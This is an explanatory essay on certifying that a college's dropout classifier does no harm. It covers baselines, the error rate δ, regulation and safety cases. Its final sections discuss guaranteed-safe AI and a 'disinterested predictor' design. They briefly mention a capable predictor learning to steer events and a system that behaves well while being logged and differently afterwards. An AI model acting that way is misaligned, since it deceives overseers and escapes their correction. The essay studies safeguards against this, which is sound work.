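Every definition of harm needs a baseline. Richens and colleagues suggest a placebo for judging a medicine and standard clinical practice for judging a doctor's decision. The college's candidate has dropout rates of 12% for type A and 31% for type B, and whether it counts as harmful depends on the baseline the college chooses.

| Baseline | Limit for type A | Limit for type B | Does the candidate meet both? |
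|---|---|---|---|
| The old classifier | 18% | 34% | yes |
| No classifier, so no tutoring | 30% | 30% | no |
| An absolute limit of 25% | 25% | 25% | no |

The candidate is better than the old classifier for both types, but type B students would do slightly better still if the college flagged nobody. A "no worse than before" certificate doesn't show this, and it sets a low standard for type B students because the old classifier was already harming them.

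The absolute limit would protect nobody here, although it sounds the strictest. Type B students drop out at a rate of at least 30% under any classifier, so the college would always get No Solution Found. It would then probably keep the old classifier, which exceeds the same limit by nine percentage points.

The convention of scoring No Solution Found as g = 0 can mislead here. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2017) defines the constraint in its insulin example as the increase in low blood sugar over the existing treatment, so keeping that treatment does give g = 0. With an absolute limit, the true value can differ from the assigned zero. If the college requires an overall dropout rate of at most 25% and keeps a classifier with a rate of 26%, the true g is one percentage point above zero, even though the convention scores it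 as zero.

Prinster and colleagues acknowledge a similar dependence. They say that any baseline can serve as the trusted policy if its risk is acceptable to the user, but that the guarantee is only as strong as the user's knowledge of what is safe. A college that has never measured how its old classifier affects students has very little such knowledge.

When a tool advises an expert, another natural baseline is the expert working alone. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) studies systems that give an expert a short list of possible labels to choose from. If a doctor would have made the right diagnosis alone and the list leaves it out, the system causes harm. Under the paper's definition, an institution can estimate, or at least bound, this harm before deployment. This is easier than the college's problem, because the correct diagnosis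 is the same whatever the doctor decides.

### What δ leaves out

δ covers the bad luck of drawing an unrepresentative sample, and nothing else. If the recorded propensities are wrong, or advisers treat the new classifier's flags differently, the guarantee may fail far more often than δ allows.

A rough calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose the college thinks there is a 20% chance that one of its assumptions is badly wrong, and it is willing to treat every such case as a failure. Its overall chance of failure is then at most

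0.20 + 0.80 × δ.

This is 24% with δ at 5% and 20.8% with δ at 1%. The stricter δ requires about 54% more students for the same safety margin. The college would do better to spend that effort checking its propensities or watching how advisers use the flags.

Better methods don't remove all of these assumptions. Even a decision based on an ideal randomised trial relies on future patients resembling those in the trial, which Sarvet and Stensrud list as a separate condition. Kallus points out that if a study left out some kinds of people, its results may not hold for them.

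A certificate for dropout covers only dropout, not effects that nobody measured. If tutoring cuts into paid work, some students may stay enrolled but go deeper into debt, and no calculation on a log without debt records will show it. Thomas and colleagues said in 2017 that their framework does not address undesirable behaviour that the user never considered.

### Who should choose the limit and δ?

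Thomas and colleagues want the user of the algorithm to choose both. They argue that people who apply machine learning often know their own field well but not statistics. A doctor can recognise dangerously low blood sugar without knowing how often a new treatment would cause it. The designer of the algorithm should therefore do the statistical work once, and each user should be free to define what counts as undesirable. A designer would find it hard to choose a definition for everyone, given how many definitions of fairness there are.

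But "user" has two meanings here. For Thomas and colleagues, it means whoever applies the algorithm, from a child with a LEGO robot to a business analyst with a spreadsheet. For Richens and colleagues, it means the person whom the decision makes better or worse off. At the college, the first is the administrator who picks the limit, and the second is the student who drops out if that limit is too lenient.

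An administrator who wants the new classifier could get it approved in many ways without making a false statement. The college could limit only the overall average, which would permit tutoring that hurts type B. It could choose a flattering baseline. It could also choose δ after seeing the result. In the earlier example, with 2,000 students in the test part and an estimate of 21.5%, the candidate passes the Hoeffding test at any δ above about 2.7%. If the college picks δ after seeing that estimate, it can pick one that the candidate passes, and δ no longer limits the probability of error.

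The limit, the baseline and δ should be fixed before anyone opens the test data. I don't think the college should fix them alone, because students, or someone who answers to them, have a better claim to decide how much risk students should bear. The college can still choose the candidate classifier.

Outsiders who are asked to choose δ may not realize that making it smaller can also do harm. With 2,000 students in the test part, lowering δ from 5% to 1% cuts the good candidate's chance of passing from about 64% to 29%. Each time it fails, the old classifier stays in use, and 45 more students in every thousand drop out than would have with the candidate. A strict δ harms those students just as a lenient one would harm others, though nobody is likely to blame the person who chose it.

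## What level of assurance do regulators and safety researchers ask for?

As of late 2026, the main European and American rules let the developer or the institution choose the limit and δ, although regulators could choose them on behalf of the people a classifier affects. This table covers the EU AI Act, the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) test for medical devices, the White House's rules for federal agencies, and guidance on models for US banks.

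| Rules | Do they ask about downstream effects? | Do they set a number? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, as risks to health, safety and fundamental rights | No |
| FDA | Yes, as benefits and risks to health, though accuracy tests often suffice in practice | No |
| US federal agencies | Yes, as expected real-world outcomes | No |
| US banks | Only effects on the bank | No |

### The EU AI Act

The Act's main duties fall on developers of "high-risk" systems. The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, lists education, employment and access to essential services among the high-risk fields, so the college's classifier could well count as high-risk.

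*Article 9*, in the European Commission's online edition, requires the developer to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights until the remaining risk is "judged to be acceptable". The developer must also test the system before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". A limit on dropout and a δ, both fixed in advance, would fit this wording well, but so would an accuracy target, because the article does not specify what the metrics should measure. *Article 15*, in the same edition, also requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the developer must declare in the instructions. A college could therefore receive a precise accuracy figure but only a written argument about the system's effects.

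CEN-CENELEC's draft European standard, *AI Risk Management* (2026), defines risk by the probability and severity of harm. It requires developers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels" itself. The German edition, DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), was open for public comment until 11 November.

The best argument for not setting a numerical limit on risk is that no single figure could suit both exam software and a surgical robot. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* called the Commission's original test, under which "any" remaining risk had to be acceptable, unworkable. It recommended weighing costs against benefits, with more guidance from regulators and more involvement of the people affected. The final Act refers to "relevant" risks instead. Without a number, though, two developers can reach opposite conclusions from the same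 evidence, and each has a commercial interest in judging its own product's risk acceptable.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the starting date from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems in the listed fields, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It cites delays in preparing standards as one reason. Systems already in use by those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly. A private college could therefore keep using its old classifier without meeting the requirements, but a redesigned replacement would have to meet them even if it helped both types of student.

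### Medical devices and their updates

The FDA asks for "reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness". Under its regulations, a device is safe if the probable benefits to health outweigh the probable risks, and effective if it gives clinically significant results in a significant portion of the patients it is meant for. Both definitions concern what happens to patients, and neither includes a probability of error.

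Most AI devices, however, reach the market by an easier route, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. For software that reads scans, this often means comparing its readings with those of experts on past cases. That is reasonable if doctors know how to act on a correct reading and will do so. This assumption needs checking, because in the UK trial of heart-scan software, good results on past scans did not lead to clearly better referrals.

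The FDA also has a procedure for updates, called a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them, and their likely benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can release updates without applying again, as long as they pass those tests. The FDA expects the manufacturer to set the pass marks in advance but does not prescribe a δ.

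Such a plan could control errors over a series of updates by comparing every version with the original and limiting the total chance of a wrong approval to 5%. But if the tests measure only accuracy, they would miss a change in how much doctors trust the model's alerts.

### Federal agencies

Memorandum M-25-21, from the White House budget office (OMB), sets the rules for federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety, such as decisions about bail, medical treatment or access to education.

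Before an agency uses such a system, it must run tests that "reflect expected real-world outcomes". It must also assess the expected benefits relative to its existing processes, and the possible effects of using or not using AI. Of the four sets of rules, this one comes closest to the college's question, because it requires a baseline and an assessment of the harm of rejecting a good system. But the agency can support the expected benefit with "qualitative analysis" alone, so it can comply without estimating any effect. A reviewer from outside the development team comments on the assessment, and a named official then signs to accept the risk.

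The agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase risk overall or seriously impede critical work. Small, temporary pilots are exempt from the minimum practices, although agencies should still follow them where they can. An agency could use such a pilot to collect the kind of log THEIA needs by drawing some predictions at random.

The rules' effect depends on which systems agencies count as high-impact. OMB presumes that AI used to screen applicants for federal jobs is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for the decision. In August 2026, the government's personnel agency (OPM) said that AI that supports the evaluation of applicants probably falls outside the category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to adopt the required practices for high-impact systems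 or stop using them. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reported that a handful of departments were still working on the practices after the deadline.

### Banks

US bank regulators replaced their guidance on models in April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences". It recommends comparing a model's outputs with real-world outcomes. For a credit model, this normally means comparing predicted defaults with actual ones, which does not measure how a loan affects the borrower's savings.

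Such a check can approve a model that causes the defaults it predicts. The lender that kept retraining its model until it correctly predicted a 40% default rate would pass the check, even though the lender's own interest rates caused half of those defaults.

The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of national banks, lets banks set their own performance thresholds. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, though they can still act on unsafe practices or violations of law. The bulletin withdrew 1997 guidance on credit scoring. The new guidance does not cover generative and agentic AI, about which the regulators plan to ask for information. A bank that follows the guidance has not shown that its model is safe for borrowers. The guidance is meant to keep banks sound, and other laws protect borrowers.

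### Failure rates in engineering

The international engineering standard IEC 61508 sets numerical limits on failures of electronic safety functions, such as a system that shuts a valve when pressure gets too high. For functions that are rarely needed, it defines four safety integrity levels by how often the function may fail when called on. The last two columns of the table show how many independent tests without failure are needed to demonstrate each rate.

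| Level | Dangerous failures when needed | Tests for 95% confidence | Tests for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | fewer than 1 in 10 | 30 | 45 |
| 2 | fewer than 1 in 100 | 300 | 460 |
| 3 | fewer than 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| 4 | fewer than 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 |

The valve's failure rate describes how it performs in use, while δ describes how often a testing procedure would approve something that breaks its limit. A δ of 5% or 10% therefore looks alarmingly lax if it is compared directly with these figures. The valve's failure rate corresponds most closely to the college's limit on dropout, and δ corresponds to the 5% or 1% that remains when the confidence level in the last two columns is subtracted from 100%.

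One of the standard's routes for hardware combines a target failure rate with a confidence level. It requires more than 90% confidence that the function meets the target, even when the target is 1 failure in 10,000. That confidence level corresponds to a δ of 10%, the same as in Weber and colleagues' experiments.

Getting a stricter limit requires much more data than getting a stricter δ. Suppose a hospital wanted to certify that a new classifier would lead to fewer than 1 death in 10,000 patients, using a log with weights of at most 1.5 and a δ of 5%. Even if no patients in the test part died, it would need about 340 million of them with the Hoeffding bound, or about 45,000 with a bound designed for rare events. The choice of bound therefore matters far more for rare, severe harms than for dropout.

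For functions that run continuously, the strictest level allows fewer than 1 dangerous failure in 100 million hours. Demonstrating this with 95% confidence would take about 34,000 years of operation without a failure, which could be divided among many identical units. So engineers also calculate failure rates from the reliability of components.

They treat software differently because a programming error causes a failure every time the same conditions occur, whereas hardware wears out at a predictable rate. IEC 61508 therefore prescribes methods of design, review and testing that become more demanding at higher levels. Wrong propensities in the college's log are like programming errors in this respect, so the college needs a separate procedure for finding them.

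### Margins in clinical trials

Medical researchers often want to show that a new treatment is not much worse than an existing one, perhaps because the new one is cheaper or has fewer side effects. In such a non-inferiority trial, they choose the largest loss of benefit they would accept, called the margin. They usually accept the new treatment if the 95% confidence interval rules out a larger loss, which limits the chance of accepting a treatment that is worse by more than the margin to 2.5%.

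The margin comes from medical judgement and evidence of how well the existing treatment works. At the college, dropout is 30% without tutoring and 26% under the old classifier, a benefit of 4 percentage points. To preserve at least half of this benefit, the college would set a margin of 2 points and could accept a new classifier with a dropout rate of up to 28%.

Weber and colleagues in effect used a margin of zero, since the new classifier had to be no worse than the old one. That protects people better, but it makes a classifier that is only as good as the old one hard to approve. A trial of two equally good classifiers would need about 7,500 students in each group for an 80% chance of ruling out a loss of 2 points, and no number of students would give it an 80% chance of ruling out any loss at all.

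A non-inferiority trial has both an error rate and a margin, the largest loss considered acceptable, and a trial with a low error rate can still have a margin that allows large losses. For example, a 2.5% chance of wrongly accepting a loss of more than 10 points may be worse for students than a 5% chance of wrongly accepting any loss.

### Safety cases

Operators in several industries, including nuclear power, write safety cases because one statistical test can't cover everything that might go wrong. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It breaks this claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil installations after the Piper Alpha disaster of 1988, which killed 167 people. AI safety researchers have since proposed them for advanced AI systems.

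The college's case might look like this.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The recorded propensities are correct | Software records; weights that average about 1 |
| Advisers will act on new flags as they did on old ones | A one-term trial with advisers |
| Next year's students resemble those in the log | A comparison of the two intakes |
| If so, the dropout rate is within the limit | THEIA's test, with a δ of 5% |
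| Dropout captures the main harm | Interviews with students; records of debt |

The δ applies only to the fourth claim. If the college thought each of the other four had a 5% chance of being false, the chance that at least one of the five is false could be as high as 25%. Writing the claims down also lets a critic identify the specific claim they dispute.

People can still write a safety case to defend a decision that has already been made. In 2006, a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire in mid-air, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. The college could misuse a good test result just as easily, which is a reason to have an outsider try to refute its safety case.

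### Guarantees from a model of the world

Some AI safety researchers want stronger assurance than tests can give. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a framework with three parts:

- **A world model** describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world.
- **A safety specification** states which effects are acceptable.
- **A verifier** checks whether the system meets the specification according to the world model, and produces a proof or a bound on the probability of failure.

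For the college, the world model would be the table of dropout rates for each type of student, with and without tutoring. The specification would be the 26% limit, and the verifier would only need to calculate the candidate's overall rate, 21.5%. There would be no sampling error and so no δ. But if the true dropout rate for tutored type A students were 25% instead of 10%, the candidate's overall rate would be 28.3%, and the classifier would break the limit even though the proof was valid.

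The best argument for this approach is that logs lack data on the most dangerous cases. A very capable system might do things that no earlier system has done, and some failures might be irreversible. Researchers cannot randomise exposure to catastrophes or wait for enough of them to estimate a rate. They can at least use a model to predict the effects of untried actions, which they cannot do with THEIA.

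Critics doubt that adequate models are possible. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that proofs about the physical world can only be proofs about approximations of it. The most worrying threats involve biology, people and societies, which are too complex to model in enough detail, and their current state is very hard to measure accurately. Better theorem-proving software does not solve this problem, because a valid proof can still start from a false description of the world.

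Defenders can reply that an incomplete model can still be useful. Engineers design bridges using simplified models with safety factors. A world model could likewise include a range of possibilities, and the verifier could require the system to be safe under all of them. Worst-case methods for non-random logs take the same approach and have the same weakness, since a range narrow enough to be useful may leave out the truth.

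The approach therefore looks most promising for narrow systems in well-understood surroundings, such as a machine controller, and much less promising for a classifier that affects people through other people's decisions. Even the college's four dropout rates are hard to know without an experiment, and they don't account for advisers who stop trusting the flags.

### Checking the effect of releasing a prediction

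*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) treats releasing a prediction as an action that can itself do harm. It describes a system whose predictor estimates how probable statements are, given its training data. Before the system releases an answer, a separate layer of software uses the predictor to estimate how likely harm is if people see the answer and how likely it is if they don't. If releasing the answer increases the log-odds of harm by more than a set threshold, the system withholds it.

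Suppose the college used such a check for each student, with dropout as the harm and a threshold of 0.1. The predictor gives the true dropout rates, and students who are not flagged get no tutoring.

| Student | Dropout if flagged | Dropout if not | Change in log-odds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 10% | 30% | −1.35 | released |
| Type B | 40% | 30% | +0.44 | withheld |

This would block every harmful flag, including those from a classifier that correctly predicts exam failure for type B students. But the check depends on the predictor's estimates. If its data suggested that tutoring cuts type B's dropout rate to 25%, the change would be −0.25 and the software would release the flag. Bengio and colleagues say explicitly that safety here is relative to the probabilities that the data support, which may differ from the truth.

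They also address predictions that influence their own accuracy. If a trusted system predicts that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and make it fail, but a prediction that it will survive may also come true. When several predictions would each be accurate once released, the surrounding software, rather than the predictor, chooses among them by explicit rules that people can audit.

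Their main worry is that a capable predictor might learn to steer events. To prevent this, they forbid training that rewards a predictor for the consequences of its released answers. Developers may not even choose between versions by how well each performed after release. They then prove that, under stated assumptions,

chance that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

When possible predictors are grouped by how well they score on the training objective, R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R_shell were one in a million and C_bad were 100, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most 1 in 10,000.

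Like δ, this bound describes a procedure rather than one finished system, but it concerns the predictors that training might have produced instead of the logs that a college might have collected. A college can calculate THEIA's safety margin from δ and its data, whereas the case for a small C_bad and R_shell rests mainly on argument. Bengio and colleagues reason that serious harm would require many coordinated errors, that very few predictors would make them by chance, and that training doesn't directly reward them. The remaining danger is that training rewards something that happens to accompany those errors.

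The theorem would not help the college much, because it does not cover harm from mistakes caused by too little data, such as tutoring that unexpectedly hurts type B students. THEIA is designed for that kind of harm, but it does not protect against a system that behaves well while the log is being collected and differently afterwards.

The two approaches also differ on whether to select a system by its consequences. THEIA searches for a classifier whose estimated effects are acceptable, which is close to what Bengio and colleagues forbid in training. Both positions make sense for the systems they concern. A classifier that only decides whether to flag a student has little ability to pursue a hidden plan, and ignoring its recorded effects would discard the best evidence about them. A system that can answer almost any question has many more ways to influence people, so rewarding it for results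 could teach it methods that nobody intended.

Well-randomised logs could still improve the predictor. Bengio and colleagues allow observed consequences to be used as data in a later training run, as long as no one uses them to reward the current predictor. Training on the college's log would then correct a false prediction that tutoring helps type B students. But once the check withheld every flag for those students, new logs would contain no type B students who had been tutored. If the college later moved its sessions to times that no longer clashed with paid work, it could not learn from the log that tutoring had become safe for them.
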